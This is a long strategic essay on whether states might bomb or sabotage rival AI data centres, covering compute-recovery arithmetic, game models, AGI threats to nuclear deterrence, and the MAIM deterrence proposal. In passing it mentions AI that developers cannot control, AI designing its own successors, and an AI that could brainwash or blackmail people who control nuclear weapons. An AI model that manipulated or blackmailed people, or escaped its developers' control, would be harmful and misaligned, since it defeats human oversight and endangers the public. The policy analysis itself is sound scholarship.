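Building times vary widely, partly because some builders start with more already in place. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it already had an empty factory, and it brought in gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began work in June 2024 on a new campus that OpenAI uses, and the first two buildings were running about 15 months later, by the end of September 2025.

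Electrical equipment can take even longer to replace. American buyers in 2025 often waited two years or more for a large transformer, because only a few manufacturers make them and they build each one to order. B's government could shorten the wait by seizing transformers meant for other customers. But it would have to persuade companies to rebuild, and insurers to cover them, even though A might attack again.

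An attacker could also target people. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists AI researchers and even investors among the possible targets, along with laboratories, chip factories and power lines. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. But thousands of people in several competing companies know how to train a large model, so killing a few of them would probably delay B less than destroying its chips would.

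### Turning lost chips into lost months

Comparing countries with different amounts of compute gives a rough estimate of how much delay a strike could cause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold difference in compute produces the same lead, destroying nine-tenths of a country's compute would set it back one to two years, and destroying half would set it back about four to seven months.

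These figures may well be too high. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computers found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, yet Epoch estimates that American models are only some months ahead of Chinese ones. The comparison is inexact because China's shortage of chips has lasted for years, whereas a country that loses its chips in a strike may keep receiving new ones.

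Suppose, with invented numbers, that B has 100 units of compute and triples its total every year. A destroys 90 units today, but B's new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. After t years B has 10 + 100 × (3ᵗ − 1) units. It gets back to 100 units after about seven months and reaches 300 in 15 months, instead of the 12 it would have taken without the strike. The last column of the table shows what happens if A also halves B's deliveries of new chips.

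| When B would have trained its decisive model | Compute the model needs | Delay if new chips keep arriving | Delay if deliveries halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 units | 7 months | 11 months |
| In one year | 300 units | 3 months | 9 months |
| In two years | 900 units | 1 month | 8 months |

A strike on existing chips does little to delay a project that is two years from completion, because nobody has yet made most of the chips it will use. By contrast, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that early attacks worked best against nuclear programmes. An early attack on AI would have to reduce the supply of new chips to have much effect. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, so a Chinese attack on America's supply would involve a third country and probably start a much larger war.

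The delays also depend on how fast B's compute was growing. If it only doubled each year, getting back to 100 units would take 11 months instead of seven. That is one reason to expect a strike on China, with its restricted chip supply, to cause a longer delay than one on the United States. The calculation also assumes that B has buildings and power ready for every new chip. If A destroyed many substations as well, new chips might sit unused in warehouses.

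B can recover faster by taking chips away from other users. In the earlier example, A destroyed B's three largest sites and 70 per cent of its chips. If B's leading AI project had been using 25 per cent of the chips, the surviving 30 per cent would be enough to replace them, but B's government would have to commandeer most of the survivors from cloud customers and rival laboratories. The project would also run less efficiently, because its chips would be spread over as many as 17 sites with slower links between them. Even so, it might lose only a few months.

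Better training methods help too, since they let developers reach the same performance with fewer chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage could slow AI but probably couldn't halt it permanently, because better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually let developers surpass today's best models without big data centres. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, a project left with a quarter of its chips could, two years later, train the model it had planned without buying any more. A would therefore have to keep attacking to hold B back, and would find fewer large targets each time.

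### How many targets, and who could hit them

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker who wanted only to interrupt the next big training run would need to hit far fewer targets, because the largest sites hold so much of the compute. Mazarr's argument is stronger against a plan to stop a rival's AI altogether, because the attacker would also have to find the smaller sites, and new ones as they opened.

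China is more exposed to a conventional strike than the United States. American bombers and cruise missiles can reach China from ships and bases in the western Pacific, while China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. The United States also has more data centres, so an attacker would have to hit more of them. Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry by physical attack would take much more than a few strikes with low casualties. So although China has the stronger motive for preventive denial while it is behind, it would probably gain less delay from an open attack than the United States would.

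Secret sabotage needs less reach. An intruder could alter a training run to make the model worse, and B's engineers might spend weeks looking for their own mistake, as Iran's did with Stuxnet. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, but that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. *Against racing to AGI* adds that security at the most advanced projects will probably improve, perhaps with AI's help, until covert sabotage no longer works. A government determined to stop such a project might then turn to missiles.

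### When leaders might think the delay worth a war

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined whether a race to AGI would tempt governments to attack. They assumed rapid technical progress and focused on its political consequences. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, used a set of variables to analyse three scenarios for preventive action. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the four most important variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025): the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, its costs, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

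#### The expected shift in power

A shift in power matters more if it is large, fast and hard to reverse. Burdette and Demelash judge an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. If companies and armies took many years to put AGI to use, a government that was behind would have time to catch up and less reason to fight. Clark concludes that the danger depends largely on whether national leaders come to believe in powerful AI.

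A RAND exercise gives some support to this emphasis on belief. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes games in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that being first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and the participants did not have to live with the consequences. But they disagreed about what to do partly because they disagreed about how much time they had, and real advisers would probably do the same.

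Mazarr expects leaders to see a more gradual change, with superintelligence coming in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and its benefits often waiting for laboratory tests or factory production. Mazarr also says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching and care as much about applying AI as about having the best model. That could change if one advance suddenly looked decisive. An abstract reposted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure to act, but might also make leaders reluctant to take great risks against a danger they can't measure.

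How long an American lead would last matters as much as its size. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival might expect the lead to be temporary, either because the rival would catch up in AI or because it would gain some other advantage. The rival would then have to get through only a few dangerous years, which is a weaker reason for war than permanent subjection.

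#### Whether an attack would work

The calculations about chips were meant to estimate this delay. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI turns out to depend on enormous amounts of compute, so that no project relies on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whether or not the country wins the race.

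Such protection is expensive, however, and Mueller warns that companies may resist it because duplicated sites and stricter security would slow their work. A credible threat to bomb data centres might therefore gain a little time even if nobody carried it out. If B spread its next training run over ten sites and lost 10 per cent of its speed, a ten-month run would take about 11 months. B might accept the extra month to make the run much harder to knock out.

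An attacker also needs to know when to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that if AI took months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A breakthrough in algorithms could catch it by surprise. Even with good warning, the attacker would face a tradeoff. Waiting would increase the delay it could get by destroying existing chips, but also the risk that its rival had already trained the model and copied the weights.

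#### What it would cost

A strike would use up weapons, do diplomatic damage and, above all, expose the attacker to the rival's retaliation. Dispersed data centres make a strike less likely to succeed. They also make these consequences worse, because an attacker who has to hit 40 sites instead of four must send a bigger force and will probably kill more people. The victim is then more likely to respond with a general war.

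Burdette and Demelash think leaders might "roll the iron dice" by attacking if they believed three things at once: that AGI was about to put them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that they could avoid escalating to a general war that might destroy them anyway. If leaders had a 30 per cent chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of their holding all three would be under 3 per cent. The beliefs are probably not independent, since leaders desperate enough to consider an attack may persuade themselves that it will work and stay limited.

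#### Whether conflict seems inevitable

A government that expects to live peacefully beside a stronger rival gains little by attacking it. The study also counts excessive demands as conflict, which covers the bad bargains Fearon described. Mueller criticises writers on AI for predicting breathtaking economic and technical change while assuming that the hostility between Washington and Beijing will not change. Both countries will eventually have new leaders, who may get on better or worse than the present ones.

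#### Which state would attack

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to launch a preventive attack than one trying to stop a rival from getting AGI first. A monopolist has an advantage to lose, so it can have a motive for preventive war even while it is ahead.

The four variables suggest why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more willing to attack than a state trying to prevent one. The monopolist has seen what AGI can do. It would be attacking a less advanced project, perhaps with better weapons, and may think its defences can limit the retaliation. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has only forecasts and must attack the stronger project. If the United States gets AGI first, as seems more likely on present evidence, it may therefore be the state most tempted to attack.

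Growth in China's compute makes a strike look less rational. If China were two years from AGI and its compute were tripling each year, destroying 90 per cent of its chips would extend an American monopoly by about a month. For a longer delay, the United States would also have to disrupt China's chip supply or keep bombing. A strike would buy more time if China were close behind, but China would then also be more likely to have finished models and saved weights that a strike couldn't reach.

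Patell and Guest note that estimates of preventive conflict vary enormously, and they place Burdette and co-authors at the low extreme and Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, at the high one. Much of the disagreement is about how sudden and decisive superintelligence would be, which neither the nuclear cases nor the 2026 attacks on data centres can settle.

### Trading a rook for a queen

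So far we have assumed that the attacker loses no AI compute, but a rival whose data centres are bombed may well retaliate against the attacker's. Suppose B expects to reach AGI in 24 months and A in 31, so B leads by seven months. A's strike sets B back by 12 months, and B's retaliation sets A back by eight.

| | B reaches AGI after | A reaches AGI after | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
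| A strikes | 36 months | 31 months | −5 months (A leads) |
| B replies in kind | 36 months | 39 months | 3 months |

The two states have together lost 20 months of work, and A has cut B's lead from seven months to three. In general, if B leads by L months, loses r months and sets A back s months in reply, its new lead is L − r + s. A reduces the gap whenever r is greater than s, but it overtakes B only if r − s is greater than L. Here r − s is four, which is less than seven. If B's reply had set A back 14 months, B's lead would have grown to nine.

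This is why Mueller thinks the threat of a reply in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. Such a state might accept an exchange in which it "trades its rook for an opponent's queen", giving up a valuable piece to take a more valuable one. It also tends to have less to lose, because its best project is worth less than the leader's.

Whether the strike benefits A depends on what A wants. If A mainly fears the period in which only B has AGI, the strike has shortened that period by four months. It has also delayed B's AGI by a year, which A could use to negotiate or improve its defences. But if A wanted AGI mainly for its own economy, it has to wait eight months longer. Meanwhile, a third state that was not attacked may overtake both. A has also started a conflict with a rival that still expects to get AGI first and now has good reason to use its lead against A.

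B can try to prevent the exchange by threatening more than a tit-for-tat attack on A's data centres. Mueller argues that punishment would probably have to do more harm than that to be effective. But A may doubt B's willingness to escalate, especially if A's attack was small or deniable. Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem for large attacks, since even a small chance of a nuclear reply could outweigh a gain of four months. They do much less to deter a cyberattack that ruins a single training run.

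#### Root's game models

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose, for illustration, that each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. A state then gets 4 instead of 3 by sabotaging a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 by sabotaging one that doesn't, so both choose sabotage and end up with 1 each. In Root's model, too, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

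Root then added "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds of play, and preemptive strikes, and each made the competition worse. Repeated play can often support cooperation because players can threaten to punish cheating, but the threat deters much less if a player expects to win the race before any punishment arrives. Cooperation became possible when Root included risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as AI that its developers can't control or that terrorists can use.

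The basic game probably makes sabotage look more attractive than it would be, because it has only one round. Neither side can wait to see what the other does, so holding back can't win restraint in return. In the exchange between A and B, A lost eight months because B retaliated, and A could have avoided that loss by not striking. A might still have struck, because it was losing. But if A and B had been level, and each expected to lose ten months in an exchange, A would have had little reason to start one. The models show which assumptions make sabotage rational, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is, since that depends on payoffs nobody has measured.

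### Following closely, or stealing the model

A state that is behind may have better options than a strike. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting that it could follow quickly and then put the technology to better use. Under this strategy, bombing or sabotaging American projects would be counterproductive because it would slow the research China hoped to copy. China would focus on espionage instead. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, which would make an American lead less frightening.

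With the same numbers as in the exchange of strikes, a successful theft is plainly better for A. Suppose A leaves B alone, B reaches AGI after 24 months, and A steals the weights three months later. B leads by three months, as it does after the exchange, but A has a working AGI after 27 months instead of 39, and neither side loses a data centre.

Theft may fail, because B will guard its best model more closely than its older ones. Stolen weights also become outdated as B trains new versions, and A needs chips to run them. If B has ten times as many chips, it can run roughly ten times as many copies, which may matter more than who had the model first. A could still learn a lot without stealing anything, because new training methods tend to spread quickly between countries through published research and people who change jobs.

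B would probably respond to an attack by moving its most important work to better-guarded sites, publishing less and screening its staff more carefully, which would make it harder for A to follow by stealing the next model. A government that wants to keep the option of following therefore has a reason, besides fear of retaliation, to leave its rival's data centres alone.

A fast follower has to survive the months in which its rival is ahead. If A's leaders expect B to use that time to sell better software or design better aircraft, they can probably tolerate waiting. Waiting would be much harder if they thought B could find and destroy their nuclear weapons with three months of AGI.

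## Preventive strikes made from fear of a later disarming strike

A government that fears a later disarming strike would want to stop its rival's AI before the rival could use it, and may therefore consider a denial strike. The government's missiles and submarines may be safe today, but it expects the model now in training at its rival's largest site to make them useless within a few years.

For State A's fear of State B's project to come true, five things have to happen:

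1. B's project succeeds, and B has AI well ahead of A's.
2. The AI gives B a weapon that works in the field as well as in simulations.
3. The weapon defeats A's second-strike capability, so that A could no longer answer an attack with unacceptable damage.
4. B uses the weapon, or exploits A's weakness by making demands that A dare not refuse.
5. A finds no countermeasure in time.

### How likely the whole chain is

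The table gives invented estimates for two leaders of State A, one doubtful and one alarmed. Each estimate is the chance of an event given that everything above it in the table has already happened, and the running totals are the products of these chances.

| Step | Doubtful leader | Running total | Alarmed leader | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project succeeds | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
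| AI yields a usable weapon | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Weapon defeats A's second strike | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| B uses or exploits it | 0.4 | 0.048 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| No countermeasure in time | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.7 | 0.18 |

The two leaders' probability estimates differ by at most 0.3 on any one step, but the alarmed leader thinks the disaster is more than seven times as likely as the other leader does.

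Even the doubtful leader might decide to attack if the loss would be terrible enough. Let P be the chance of the whole chain, L the loss to A if it happens, r the share of the risk that a strike would remove, and C the expected cost of the strike. Striking is better than doing nothing if

r × P × L > C.

Suppose a strike would halve the risk by giving A more time to prepare. Diplomatic harm and conventional retaliation would set A back by 1, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a nuclear war, in which A would lose 100. C is therefore 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2. If falling under B's control would be as bad as a nuclear war, L is 100, and the doubtful leader expects to gain only 0.5 × 0.024 × 100 = 1.2 from striking, which is less than C. But if the leader thinks permanent subjection would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war, the expected gain is 12, or six times C.

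The same reasoning applies to the risks of the strike. If the strike carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, C would be 11, and most of the advantage would disappear. A very large loss is therefore enough to justify the strike only if it is much worse than the war that the strike might start. If the two are about equally bad, A's decision depends mainly on whether bombing the data centres would remove more risk than it created.

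A long chain of steps can also make a danger look smaller than it is, because anyone can split a prediction into more steps and multiply their probabilities. B may have several ways to complete a step. If it could threaten A's forces by three independent methods, each with a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 0.66.

### The case for concern

Advanced AI might threaten a nuclear arsenal by finding the weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones could constantly watch mobile missile launchers while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence almost in real time. Seabed sensors could warn of submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed two other possibilities, disabling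 command networks and improving missile defences, in a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez.

Some writers expect the military advantage from advanced AI to be overwhelming. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that it would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The survey also mentions the idea that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

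These methods would be more dangerous together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that with truly effective missile defence, a state could strike first even if it missed some of its enemy's weapons. Suppose A has 400 warheads, B destroys 90 per cent of them, and B's defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. If A retaliated with all its surviving warheads, 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4 would get through. The prospect of losing four cities would still deter most governments, but if both figures were 95 per cent, only one warhead would get through on average.

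Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put a narrower version of the worry to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 March 2025. He asked the senators to imagine an AI laboratory announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Such a system might be good enough at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences to allow a "splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists call a first strike splendid if it leaves the victim almost nothing to retaliate with. The attack in Mitre's example disables the enemy's retaliatory *cyber*strike, but he did not say it would disable missiles or submarines. To disable a nuclear deterrent, B would also have to hack into nuclear command systems, and would still have to deal with the weapons themselves.

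Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that if a state believed its rival was close to AI that could "instantly neutralize its nuclear deterrent", the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even if the state's information was incomplete. He thought the usual reasons for expecting restraint were weaker in this case. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence, set up talks between their armed forces and agree on ways to build confidence, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

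Brundage is persuasive about haste, since a government with a month to decide will probably misjudge all five steps. But fast progress in software makes only the first step more likely, and perhaps the second if the weapon is itself software. B would still have to build and deploy the sensors or interceptors. Mitre noted that in military history, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

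### Fearon's reply

Fearon mainly disputes the third step, and he gives several reasons for doubting that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power.

The first is complexity. B would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. If A had 100 separate launchers and B had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, B's chance of destroying them all would be only about 37 per cent. A single surviving submarine might carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

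B also couldn't test the plan. Engineers improve an air traffic control system by watching it work every day, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy that has not revealed its arrangements. B's AI could run simulations, but however intelligent it was, it would have to assume what those arrangements were, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether the resulting forecasts were accurate or badly misleading.

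A can add to this uncertainty by acting at random. If a commander chooses a submarine's route by tossing coins in private, no amount of intelligence will let B predict it, because B doesn't have the information it would need. But a random route would not hide a submarine that B's sensors were already following.

Decoys help with that problem. The more A deploys, the harder it is for B to combine signals from many sensors and decide which ones come from real weapons, a task known as sensor fusion. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that some sensor fusion problems are too hard for any possible computer. Such results often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so an attacker might still do well with good guesses. But Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*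 describes his view that AI may become a "fog of war machine" that protects nuclear deterrence by making deception more effective.

A can counter cyberattack with the isolated command systems and printed codes mentioned earlier. It could counter missile defence with hypersonic missiles or weapons that travel partly through orbit, both of which can change course unpredictably. It could also avoid using missiles by smuggling bombs into B's cities or hiding them at sea. Fearon notes that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, partly because it worried about American missile defences. He also reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

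Many of these measures are also relevant to the fifth step, because A could adopt them while B was still building the factories and training the crews for its design. Shelters and decoys, for example, do not require AGI.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's biggest problem. He argues that if writers may credit AGI with any power physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no defence against them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that people can set limits on the powers they credit to AGI. They suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

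Fearon's argument is stronger as long as B's weapon depends on seeing, reaching and destroying physical objects, since A can keep adding objects and moving them. It is weaker for a small or neglected arsenal. It also assumes that A notices the danger early enough, and A might not if B makes a secret breakthrough in submarine detection.

### Smaller improvements and a crisis

B could make a war more likely even if it could never disarm A completely. Fearon accepts that AGI might reduce the damage B could expect from A's retaliation if A left its forces unchanged. He doubts this would tempt B's leaders into a planned attack in peacetime, and thinks the greater danger would come in an intense crisis, when each side feared the other was about to strike.

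In the earlier model of reciprocal fear, the threshold for striking was about 0.95 when both sides had secure forces. Suppose AI lets B destroy more of A's weapons, so that B loses 70 instead of 90 if it strikes alone, and 85 instead of 95 if both strike. The threshold falls to 70 / (70 + 15), or about 0.82. B would still suffer terrible losses in any war, but it would need less evidence of a coming attack before striking, and A's leaders would know this.

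A's countermeasures could also be dangerous. If its leaders doubted that their forces would survive, they might decide to launch on the first warning, or let local commanders fire without orders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear systems. Rodriguez reports that Lalwani and Winter-Levy worry that AI could encourage riskier nuclear postures and shorten response times even if deterrence survived.

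In that kind of crisis, A and B would be considering strikes on each other's missiles. Bombing B's training site would help A little, because B would already have its improved weapons. A would have to attack the site years earlier, without a crisis to justify the attack.

### What leaders believe

A's decision depends on what its leaders believe about these five steps, even if Fearon is right about what AGI could do. Mueller argues that decision-makers' expectations matter more for deterrence than the speed of progress towards AGI or its real consequences. Mitre told the senators that perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology.

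These perceptions may be badly wrong in either direction. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people often overrate new technologies during a period of hype and later trust them too little. Mueller advises the leader in the race not to oversell AGI's military potential. But he concedes that the US government has a relatively small voice, and that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate in order to attract investors. Such exaggeration may add to Beijing's fear of a disarming strike.

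Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They also doubt that China or the United States would go to war over apparently harmless activity in a nuclear-armed rival's laboratories. But leaders might change their minds if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Some leaders already talk as if the stakes were total. The article quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

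Leaders in Beijing would also have to judge American intentions. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might be uncertain about: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Private companies do most of the American work on AI, but that may not reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

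An American promise of restraint would be hard to believe, because of the commitment problem and because a later president might want different things. But even a doubtful promise could help. If it lowered the alarmed leader's estimate in the table of the chance that B would use or exploit its weapon from 0.6 to 0.3, the estimated risk of the whole chain would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, as large a reduction as the imagined strike achieved.

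Better submarines, decoys and communications could produce the same reduction by making a countermeasure more likely to arrive in time. They would cost a lot of money but be much less likely to cause immediate war. The case for bombing therefore also requires believing that A can't protect its forces by cheaper and safer means. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make such preparations, including ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

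### Why the attack is still preventive denial

If A bombed B's data centre, it might say that it did so to protect its own nuclear forces. The attack would still be preventive, because B had no weapon that could disarm A and might never have planned to use one. It would also be a denial strike, because it would destroy chips and interrupt training but leave B's missiles ready to fire. A would then have to rely on the nuclear forces it feared losing to deter B from retaliating.

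Brundage calls such an attack "preemptive war". Governments would have a good reason to use the same term because, as Mueller notes, preemptive war may be legal, whereas preventive war usually is not. The term would fit better if B had finished the weapon and was preparing to use it.

But by then B would probably have copied the finished weights to other sites, and A would have lost its best chance to stop the AI.

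If A wants to act while bombing would still work, it has to rely on its weakest forecasts. While B is still training the model, nobody knows whether it will produce a useful weapon, let alone one that would work against A's submarines. A might learn much more from B's first military exercises, but by then it would be too late to prevent B from having the model.

But B would still have to turn the finished weights into a weapon. If its plan needs 10,000 interceptors or a network of sensors across the Pacific, A may have years to respond after the model is finished. Mueller expects countries to need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their armed forces and economies. A cyberweapon could be ready much sooner, though B would still need some way to keep A from restoring its systems. A's case for striking before the weights are finished is therefore strongest when it fears software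 weapons, but these are the least able to destroy a nuclear arsenal by themselves.

### When the first state to reach AGI attacks

The state that is ahead may also have this fear. Suppose B already has AGI and A is six months behind. B's leaders may worry that A's system will threaten B's nuclear forces in turn, and they may bomb A's data centres to keep their monopoly. Burdette and Demelash thought this kind of attack was the more likely of the two.

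MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar temptation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If a leading military power expects its rivals to develop effective missile defences, it may feel pressure to strike before it loses its advantage. It might attack the rivals' laboratories or factories, or it might launch a preventive disarming strike against their missiles while its own missiles could still get through.

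B would know more about the early steps of the chain than A did, because it had completed them itself. Suppose B's leaders put the chance that A's project succeeds at 0.95 and the chance that it yields a usable weapon at 0.9, but otherwise agree with the doubtful leader. The overall probability is then about 0.05, roughly twice the doubtful leader's figure. But B could use its own AGI to develop countermeasures. If that halved the chance that no countermeasure would arrive in time, the overall probability would fall to about 0.026. Fear of being disarmed would then give B little more reason to attack than it gave A, and B's additional motive would mostly be the wish to keep its advantage.

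That advantage may be short-lived. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one whose AI is only slightly behind. B would then have reason to hurry while the gap was still wide.

B would also have to decide how safe an attack was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

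V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D is the loss if the attempt fails and I is the cost of mounting the attack. If D is 100 and I is 1, the gain must be at least 102 when the chance of success is 0.5, about 12 when it is 0.9, and about 2 when it is 0.99. Each improvement in B's ability to disarm A would therefore make smaller prizes seem worth a nuclear war.

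The same paper contrasts this with the race to AGI, where it says there is no credible threat of a second strike because AGI would let its owner dominate the other side completely. This assumes that the later steps of the chain would follow. If B's AGI could not yet find A's submarines, A could answer an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons, and B's monopoly on AGI would not protect B's cities.

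## How confusing the two logics distorts claims about stability

During the Cold War, each superpower held back from a nuclear attack because it could not prevent the other's retaliation, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks and colleagues modelled Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on it, hoping that states able to sabotage each other's AI projects would have a similar reason not to race for superintelligence. Supporters and critics have since applied lessons about missiles to data centres, but some of those lessons are wrong for data centres or cover only half of what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

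### What MAIM threatens

MAIM is meant to deter bids for dominance. The clearest example is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A state that managed this might get so far ahead that nobody could resist it, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger its rivals as well as itself. In either case, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable the project rather than wait.

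*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a ladder of escalation for these attacks. A government would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks. At the top of the ladder are wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether the milder methods work.

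Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, accept inspections, and build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill few people.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What provokes the response** | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance |
| **The response** | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of the AI project |
| **When it comes** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
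| **What it does to the rival** | Punishes it | Delays or stops it |
| **What must stay vulnerable** | Cities | AI projects |

The threatened response is therefore a preventive denial strike. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that it is not retaliation. They call it "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But that action was meant to stop Iran from acquiring a bomb, so "prevention" would be the better word for both.

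The choice of word affects the argument over who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that other states could consider it an act of war. That would be a good answer if a government announced that it wanted to rule its rivals, but it is weaker if a company is training a model to sell software and a foreign intelligence service has to guess how it will be used.

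### Two things people mean by stability

Under MAD, stability means that nobody launches a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it can mean that nobody attacks or that nobody makes a bid for dominance, and either can be true without the other.

| | Nobody attacks | Somebody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody makes a bid** | The result MAIM's supporters want | A false alarm, and perhaps a war |
| **Somebody makes a bid** | One state may come to dominate without a fight | The bid is delayed, perhaps at the price of a war |

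A threat that governments are more ready to carry out may discourage bids, but it will also cause more attacks if some states bid anyway. Much of the disagreement about whether MAIM is stable comes from this tradeoff. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr mainly worry about attacks, while Hendrycks and Khoja also count slower or less reckless bids as a success.

#### Whether sabotage would deter a bid

The RAND critics doubted that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. A state that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as the sabotage would have destroyed. Nuclear retaliation is different because it destroys cities that the attacker would have kept by staying at peace.

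Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bid costs State B 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage has a probability s of stopping the bid for good, the bid is worth (1 − s) × 100 − 10 to B, which is positive only if s is below 0.9. If sabotage only delays the project and reduces the prize by a fifth, the bid is still worth 70. State A would then have to add punishment with an expected loss to B of more than 70 to make B prefer giving up.

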